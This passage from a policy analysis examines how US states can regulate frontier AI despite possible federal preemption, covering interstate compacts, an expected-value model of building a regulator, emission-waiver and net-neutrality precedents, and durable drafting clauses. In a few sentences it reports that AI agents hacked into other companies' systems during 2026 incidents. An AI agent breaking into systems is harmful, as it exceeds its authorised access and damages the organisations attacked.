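| Routine updates | Each legislature or agency acts separately | About four months, within limits set in advance |
| Changes outside those limits | One legislature can act alone | Every member must approve changes to the text |
| Durability | Any state can repeal its law | A state can leave, but only by statute and with notice |
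| Compact Clause risk | Very low | Low to serious, depending on the commission's powers |
| Effect of losing in court | Directly affects one state's law | Could disable the shared staff in every state |

The compact would add only modest durability, because a legislature could still leave after a 90-day exit period. A longer period would bind members more firmly, but it would weaken the compact's best argument for not needing Congress's consent. The compact would do more to restrain governors, who could not withdraw on their own as Youngkin tried to do.

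A compact is therefore a poor choice for safety rules, which need to change often and which California may want to tighten before its partners are ready. It would work better for evaluators, who need a stable employer, legal protection and access to several companies' secrets. States could begin with matching laws and a written agreement between their agencies, use these to run a small incident desk, and bring the desk under a compact if it worked.

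California might still refuse to join. Neither it nor New York belongs to the insurance compact, perhaps because large states can afford their own experts and don't like being outvoted. California would pay more than half of the AI commission's first budget but have only one of three votes. In return it would get faster reports from other states, evaluators that companies would find harder to play off against each other, and partners to share the blame for an unpopular order. A small state like Vermont would gain much more, because it could never hire 30 evaluators of its own. If the founders want new members, they should let small states use the evaluators for a modest fee before asking them to join.

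## Planning for a change of administration

If a state hires evaluators or opens an incident desk, Congress could make that investment worthless with one statute. A new Congress takes office on January 3, 2027, and a new president on January 20, 2029, and either could change what states may do. Disclosure rules cost so little that they are worth passing under almost any federal policy, but an expensive regulator is harder to justify because its value depends on how long the state can keep it running.

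### Incentives under four federal positions

The federal government can ignore frontier AI safety, fight the states that regulate it, or set a minimum or maximum standard. A state has different reasons to act in each case.

| Incentive | Absence | Active opposition | Federal floor | Federal ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filling a gap | Strong | Strong | Weaker; only dangers the floor misses | Only for subjects outside the ceiling |
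| Fear of lost grants | Low | High | Low | Low if the state obeys |
| Fear of wasted effort | Moderate | High | Low | Very high for anything stricter |
| Political credit | Goes to whoever acts first | Depends on the president's popularity in the state | Modest | Mostly for protest |
| Influence over later federal law | High | High, if the state law survives | Moderate; states can test stricter rules | Low |
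| Temptation to rely on other states | Strong | Strongest; another state can fight the lawsuit | Moderate | Weak, since no state can do much |

The situation in December 2026 combines the first two columns. Congress has passed nothing, and the White House opposes state laws while running its own voluntary testing.

Many state officials would prefer that the federal government regulate AI. Daniel Didech, the lead House sponsor of Illinois's frontier law, told NBC News, "The states shouldn't be doing this." The Center for American Entrepreneurship's *America needs a consistent national approach to AI regulation* (2026) cites the remark as an argument against the Illinois bill. (The group's corporate advisers include Meta and Amazon.) But Didech voted for the bill. A lawmaker can consistently think a federal law would be best and a state law is better than nothing.

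Federal opposition to state AI safety policy creates different political incentives for Democrats and Republicans. *Newsom's big AI swings put 2028 in focus* (Curi, 2026) describes Democrats with national ambitions using AI safety to draw a contrast with Trump. For them, a fight with the White House is part of the benefit. A Republican legislator in Utah who backed the same policy had to defy a president of his own party.

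State laws also give Congress something to bargain with, as the House draft in June showed. If no state had acted, companies would have had less reason to accept a federal law. A federal ceiling on state standards removes most of that bargaining power, because states can no longer threaten to go further.

### When a regulator is worth building

Suppose a regulator costs 20 to build and then produces benefits of 10 a year after its running costs. The units could be millions of dollars. At the end of each year there is a chance *h* that Congress preempts the law and the benefits stop for good. The state is sure of the first year's benefit, gets the second with probability 1 − *h*, the third with probability (1 − *h*)², and so on. The expected total is:

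10 + 10(1 − *h*) + 10(1 − *h*)² + … = 10/*h*

| Yearly chance of preemption | Expected benefit | Net benefit to one state that pays 20 | Net benefit to each of three states that pay 6.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 100 | 80 | 93.3 |
| 0.25 | 40 | 20 | 33.3 |
| 0.50 | 20 | 0 | 13.3 |
| 0.60 | 16.7 | −3.3 | 10 |

So a state acting alone should build the regulator if *h* is 0.25 but not if it is 0.6. If three states split the cost, building it is worthwhile even at 0.6.

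That last result depends on two generous assumptions. The first is that each of the three states gets the full 10 a year. This is plausible for evaluators who examine the same few companies for all three states, but much less so for staff who answer questions from local officials. The second is that the regulator is fully working from the first day. If it needs a year to hire people, and preemption could come during that year, the expected benefit falls to 10(1 − *h*)/*h*. At *h* = 0.6 that is 6.7, so the three states would only break even.

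The calculation also ignores the benefit a state gets from other states' rules. Oregonians, for example, can already read the safety frameworks that developers publish for California. If California's regulator gave Oregon 8 of the 10 units of benefit, Oregon's own regulator would add only 2 a year. At *h* = 0.25, those 2 units a year are worth 8 in total, well below the cost of 20. Oregon would be right to rely on California, but if California reasoned the same way, neither state would have a regulator.

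Preemption isn't equally likely every year, either. Suppose *h* is 0.6 in each of the next two years and 0.1 after that, because a friendlier government is expected. Acting now would bring 10 in the first year, 4 in the second and 16 from all later years, for a total of 30 and a net benefit of 10. But a state could also wait two years and build only if Congress had not preempted it by then. The chance of that is 16 percent, and the regulator would then be worth 100 − 20 = 80, so the expected value of waiting is 12.8. Waiting is slightly better on these numbers because the state avoids paying for a regulator that will probably not last. Acting now becomes better if benefits in the first two years are worth more than 12 a year instead of 10, which is plausible if recursive self-improvement could begin in 2027.

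Several things that matter are missing from the model:

- *Lost grants.* If the state lost 3 a year in federal money, the expected benefit at *h* = 0.25 would fall from 40 to 28, still enough to justify building.
- *What replaces the state law.* The model counts all preemption as a loss. If Congress enacted equally good protection, residents would be no worse off, and the state would have lost only its building cost.
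- *The effect of acting on h.* A tenth state law might push companies to demand preemption, or give more members of Congress a home-state law to defend.
- *Uncertainty about the 10.* Most years a safety regulator prevents nothing visible, and once in a long while it might prevent a catastrophe. Nobody can estimate that average well.

The model is therefore more useful for comparing options than for deciding whether to act at all. It ranks low-cost rules and shared staff highest when the future is uncertain, and independent regulators highest when it is not.

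### California's vehicle-emission waivers

The history of car pollution rules shows how states behave when the federal government grants and withdraws permission to regulate. California began regulating vehicle emissions before Congress did. The first federal law, in 1965, left states free to set their own standards, and several did. *Comment on CARB's Sept. 22, 2025 Emergency Amendment* (Office of the New York State Attorney General, 2025) recounts that automakers complained of a patchwork. In 1967 Congress barred states from setting emission standards for new cars, with an exception for any state that had adopted its own before March 30, 1966. Only California had, and it has kept that privilege for almost sixty years.

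California must ask the federal Environmental Protection Agency for a waiver before enforcing a new vehicle emission standard. The agency has to grant it unless California's reasoning is arbitrary, the state has no compelling need for the rule, or the standard conflicts with the Clean Air Act's requirements, such as giving companies enough time to comply. In 1977 Congress let other states adopt California's rules if they copied them exactly and gave manufacturers two years' notice. By 2025, 17 states and the District of Columbia had adopted at least some of them. Together with California, they accounted for about 40 percent of new car registrations, according to the Congressional Research Service's *California and the Clean Air Act (CAA) Waiver* (2025).

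California received more than 100 waivers and authorizations with little trouble until the standards began to cover greenhouse gases:

| Year | Federal action |
|---|---|
| 2008 | George W. Bush's EPA refuses a waiver, the only refusal so far |
| 2009 | Barack Obama's EPA grants it |
| 2019 | Trump's EPA withdraws a later waiver |
| 2022 | Biden's EPA restores it |
| 2025 | Congress and Trump repeal three waivers |
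| 2026 | EPA sends Congress four more, and a judge intervenes |

In 2009 California used its restored power to set vehicle emissions standards as a bargaining tool. It agreed to treat compliance with new national greenhouse-gas standards as compliance with its own through model year 2016, and the country got stricter standards than before. This is perhaps the best precedent for using state AI laws to shape a federal one.

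States did not retreat much after the EPA withdrew California's waiver in 2019. California and 22 other states sued. In 2020, five automakers signed binding agreements with California to keep cutting emissions nationwide. Minnesota, Nevada and Virginia adopted California's car rules in 2021, before Biden's EPA restored the waiver. They probably expected the loss to be temporary.

The 2025 repeal was harder to wait out because Congress used the Congressional Review Act, which lets it cancel a recent agency rule by simple majority and stops the agency from issuing a similar one without a new law. Trump's EPA sent the waivers to Congress on February 14 as if they were rules. The Senate's parliamentarian concluded that the act did not apply to them, but senators voted to override her, according to the law firm Van Ness Feldman. Trump signed the repeals on June 12, and California and ten other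 states sued the same day, according to Jones Day's *Active Battle Over the California Clean Air Act Waiver Continues* (2025).

On June 6 Washington State, which had adopted the standards, suspended for six months its requirements that manufacturers sell more zero-emission vehicles. Washington Department of Ecology's *Ecology Director Casey Sixkiller responds to federal attempts* (2025) says the pause would give the state time to resolve the legal questions. Other states that had adopted the standards turned to policies that needed no waiver, such as rebates, charging stations and clean-fuel rules, according to The Daily Climate's *States ramp up electric vehicle incentives as Trump revokes California emissions authority*.

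As a fallback, California adopted emergency regulations in September that let carmakers follow either the newer standards or the previous ones while the courts decided. Six of the states that use California's rules wrote in support. Restoring a full set of older standards was more difficult, and in November regulators removed a vote on it from their agenda (Nieves, 2025, *California regulators postpone vote to restore pre-Trump clean-car rules*).

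States sometimes retreat for their own reasons as well as federal ones. CCJ's *Vermont, Oregon pause adoption of California emission regs* lists four states (Vermont, Oregon, Maryland and Massachusetts) that delayed California's truck rules before Congress had finished voting. Maryland acted on April 4, almost four weeks before the first House vote. It also suspended penalties for carmakers that missed electric-vehicle targets in 2027 and 2028, according to SEMA, a car-parts trade group that opposes the targets. Vermont's governor pointed to a shortage of affordable vehicles and convenient charging. These states doubted whether the rules were practical, and federal hostility made it easier to act on those doubts.

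Maryland may also have relied on others. The BayNet's *Maryland Advanced Clean Cars II Rule* notes that the state signed the letter supporting California's fallback but was not among the eleven states that sued over the repeal. It did join a different lawsuit, over money for charging stations, so it may have been choosing where to use its lawyers' time.

In June 2026 the EPA sent Congress four more waivers, one of them from 2009. On September 2, while the challenge to the 2025 repeal was still pending, Judge Beryl Howell temporarily blocked the move and criticized the agency's "gamesmanship". Shepardson (2026) writes in *US judge bars EPA effort to send California vehicle emissions rules* that a future Democratic president could not easily restore California's authority if the administration succeeded.

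Under the California waiver system, every state's rule depends on the same federal permission, so losing a waiver affects all of those rules at once. State AI laws instead rest on each state's own authority, and Congress would have to pass an ordinary statute to displace them, which normally takes 60 votes in the Senate. If Congress ever offers states waivers from a federal AI ceiling, permission written into the statute itself would be much safer than permission that an agency grants and a simple majority in Congress can cancel.

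### Net neutrality after the federal repeal

States had more success when the federal government gave up a subject completely. The FCC voted in December 2017 to repeal its net-neutrality rules. Washington, Oregon, Vermont and California passed their own laws in 2018, and several governors issued executive orders. The state laws carried different legal risks. Washington and California regulated internet providers directly, while Oregon and Vermont refused to buy service from providers that didn't treat traffic equally.

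California passed the strictest state net neutrality law. The Justice Department sued on September 30, 2018, the day the governor signed it, and the state soon agreed not to enforce it until a court had ruled on the FCC's repeal of the federal rules. In 2019 the court struck down the FCC's ban on state rules but left most of the repeal in place. The Justice Department dropped its suit in February 2021, a few weeks after Biden took office. A judge then refused industry's request to block the law, and California began enforcing it in March. In 2022 the Ninth Circuit upheld the judge's decision, agreeing that the FCC could not stop states from regulating internet providers in this way after giving up its own power to do so.

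The law then stayed in force through two further federal reversals, so customers in California kept their protection. The FCC restored national rules in 2024 and chose not to override California's, and a federal appeals court struck down the national rules in January 2025.

The federal government has made a similar argument about cars. According to the Environmental Law Institute's *The Endangerment Finding Aftermath*, the government has claimed that federal law blocks state limits on vehicle carbon emissions while trying to nullify its own authority over those emissions. Whether this argument also fails will depend on the wording of the statutes, because Congress expressly preempted state vehicle standards but has never expressly preempted state rules on net neutrality or frontier AI.

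California waited almost 30 months between signing its net-neutrality law and enforcing it. The delay cost little because the attorney general enforces the law and the state had built no new agency. A staff of 50 AI evaluators, at $25 million a year, would have cost more than $60 million over the same period and might have had nothing to do. A state expecting a lawsuit could pass its law immediately but hire in stages.

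### What moved states on AI in 2026

The threat of federal action does not seem to have discouraged legislators from introducing bills. MultiState counted 1,561 AI bills in 45 states by March 2026, about 30 percent more than in all of 2025, according to the Center for American Entrepreneurship. Curi cites a much lower count from the National Conference of State Legislatures, just over 600 bills in 47 states, but that count also rose, by 24 percent. The trackers presumably define an AI bill differently. Introducing a bill takes very little effort, so these figures are weak evidence about which laws states are willing to pay for.

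The bills also became narrower. ABC News reported in June that lawmakers were replacing broad proposals, many of which governors had vetoed or otherwise derailed, with more targeted ones. That would probably have happened without Trump's order. Federal pressure had a clearer effect on particular bills, such as one in Tennessee whose sponsor removed its frontier AI requirements after a White House call. As of June, the administration had given no sign that it had withheld money from any state over an AI law.

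In September, five Democratic governors acted within about a month. Their orders differ more than the headlines suggested:

| State | What the governor did | Direct effect on frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| California | Set deadlines for two new laws and ordered a study of stronger powers | None yet |
| Illinois | Created an unpaid AI Cabinet to write proposals through 2027 | None |
| Oregon | Ordered standards for buying and using frontier models | Possible, for companies that sell to the state |
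| Maryland | Set rules for data centers | None on model safety |
| Virginia | Tightened standards for data centers | None on model safety |

*Pritzker establishes AI cabinet in Illinois amid calls for greater regulation* (Szalinski, 2026) describes the Illinois group, which will also advise on responding to AI incidents, according to *Gov. Pritzker creates AI Cabinet to assess risks, recommend safeguards* (Miller, 2026). *Governors take major actions on AI* (Teale, 2026) covers Virginia's order. According to *Oregon executive order advances AI safety, oversight* (Whole Community News, 2026), Oregon's chief information officer has until December 22 to propose how to carry out the state's order, which covers outside safety reviews and whether a "kill switch" requirement is viable.

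All five orders cost little, and a governor can reverse any of them. Based on the calculation, we would expect such orders from states that want to act but aren't sure how long a rule will last, but we would also expect them from governors near an election who wanted to do something before their legislatures returned.

Federal inaction only partly explains the timing of the Illinois and California orders. The White House had opposed state laws since December 2025, and Congress had been stalled for much longer. The new factor was a summer of incidents, followed in September by a former Anthropic researcher's public warnings. *Pritzker assembling Illinois Artificial Intelligence Cabinet to assess possible AI threats* connects those warnings to the Illinois order. California's order cites federal leaders' failure to act, as well as AI agents that hacked other companies and apparent attempts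 to use AI to create bioweapons.

Newsom's decisions offer the nearest thing to a comparison, because he faced a similar question three Septembers in a row.

| September | Federal position | Known incidents | Newsom's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Biden's order in force, with mandatory reports on the largest models | None comparable to 2026 | Vetoed a bill with shutdown requirements |
| 2025 | Biden's order revoked; Congress had nearly blocked state laws | None comparable to 2026 | Signed a disclosure law |
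| 2026 | Voluntary testing; White House opposed to state laws | AI agents had broken into other companies' systems | Ordered a study of shutdown powers and embedded verifiers |

Federal withdrawal may have been enough to get a disclosure law, and shutdown powers may have become acceptable only after the incidents. Three decisions by one governor, Gavin Newsom, can't prove this, and other things changed too. The 2025 bill was milder than the one he vetoed. Curi reports that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the two bills he signed in September 2026 and that frontier laboratories were already working toward shutdown tools. Newsom is also widely expected to run for president.

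Public opinion is easier to see in the fight over data centers, which have become broadly unpopular. Sloan lists two Republican governors, Utah's Spencer Cox and Texas's Greg Abbott, among those restricting data center development. None of the five governors who acted on AI in September was a Republican, although the incidents alarmed people in every state. Party loyalty, or fear of the White House, seems to have affected which officials responded and on which subject. By November, Cox and another Republican had signed the National Governors Association's principles, which call for safety reviews, though signing principles carries much less political risk than signing a law.

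### What the elections change

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, which makes a simple ban on state AI laws much less likely before 2029. Congress could still trade state laws for federal safety rules, especially since Trump would have to sign the bill. The chance that Congress displaces the frontier laws seems to be about 10 to 20 percent a year in 2027 and 2028. At 15 percent, the regulator in the calculation would be worth about 67, more than three times its cost. Throughout that period, the executive branch can still sue states and threaten their grants.

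California is changing governors too. Newsom leaves office on January 4, 2027, and his order's remaining deadlines fall later that year. His successor, Xavier Becerra, could revoke the order but not the two statutes behind it. Becerra shows little sign of wanting to revoke it. He has already promised to pursue shutdown powers and, according to the Governor of California, called the work of Newsom's panel "a starting point that I will build on". But his statement did not mention limits on computing for research, the most ambitious part of the November report, so he may support that part less than the rest.

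The 2028 election could help or hurt the states. Curi names Newsom and Pritzker as Democratic contenders, along with Kamala Harris, who has called for slowing the development of advanced AI. A president with these views would probably support stronger federal rules. But governors who defend state authority may see more value in a single national standard once they run the federal government, and companies would ask for a ceiling on state rules in return for their support. A sympathetic president could therefore make preemption more likely, though on much better terms. Another president opposed to regulation could let the voluntary commitments of 2026 lapse. State lawmakers should write laws that make sense whichever candidate wins.

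### Laws that can outlast an administration

A sunset date makes a law expire unless the legislature renews it. Sunset dates are useful for technical details that age quickly, such as a compute threshold or a required test, and they can win over legislators who fear a permanent mistake. They are poorly suited to incident reporting, which will be needed whatever the models look like. If a law expired on December 31, 2028, companies would urge the legislature to wait and see what the new president did before renewing the law. A date in mid-2031 would give legislators two years of evidence about the next administration.

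Unlike a sunset, a review clause leaves a law in force when the legislature is too divided or distracted to renew it. Oregon's governor must reconsider every three months whether the September order is necessary, but the order stays in force until she or a successor ends it.

A trigger ties a state duty to a federal event. In Illinois and Virginia, for example, the Medicaid expansion ends if the federal government pays less than 90 percent of its cost. The interoperability clauses in the frontier AI laws work partly like triggers, because they let developers follow an equivalent federal rule instead. A fuller trigger would suspend the state duty rather than repeal it, and would specify when the duty resumes.

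| Federal event | What the state law would do |
|---|---|
| Companies sign a stronger voluntary accord | Nothing, because nobody can enforce the accord |
| Congress requires incident reports from January 2030 | Keep the state duty until then, and afterward accept copies of the federal reports |
| A new president stops enforcing a federal floor | Restore the state duty after 60 days' notice |
| A new president stops enforcing a federal ceiling | Keep the duty suspended, since the ceiling is still law |
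| Congress repeals the federal rule, or a court strikes it down | Restore the state duty automatically |

The statute could require the responsible agency to decide whether a triggering event has occurred and publish its finding within 30 days. Companies could challenge the finding in court. The statute should also define nonenforcement by something measurable, such as whether a federal office has stopped accepting reports. Otherwise, officials who dislike a president will be tempted to find nonenforcement too readily.

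California's emergency car rules suggest adding a fallback in case of lawsuits. If a judge blocked the duty to publish a safety framework, for example, a duty to file it confidentially could take effect automatically until the appeal ended.

A state can also set minimum standards in its own law that stay in force if federal standards weaken. In 2019, California's legislature passed a bill to preserve federal environmental standards from before Trump's first term as state minimums, but Newsom vetoed it. For AI, a state could turn the basic promises in the September accord into legal duties. The six signatories would find it awkward to call these duties unworkable because they have already agreed to them. The law could let an agency raise the standards by regulation but allow only the legislature to lower them.

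Finally, a state can prepare its regulator to hand over its powers, so that the state loses less if it has to give them up. In the calculation, one state loses 3.3 by building a regulator when *h* is 0.6. If the staff, software and records would still be worth more than that after preemption, building the regulator becomes worthwhile. A federal agency might hire the evaluators or take over the incident desk, and the state could keep some evaluators to test models it buys.

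The federal government can also hand duties to the states. Under a 1970 law, states may run their own workplace-safety programs if these are at least as effective as the federal one. More than twenty do, and the federal government pays up to half the cost. Congress could offer a similar arrangement for AI, and a state with trained evaluators would be ready to accept it.

The legislature has to authorize a handover to the federal government in advance. The state agency needs legal power to lend staff, carry out federal duties under an agreement, and send confidential reports to a federal office that will protect them. Company names, incident categories and dates should follow a common format so that another agency can use the records. The state should also keep its own copy of the records, because a later president could close the federal office.
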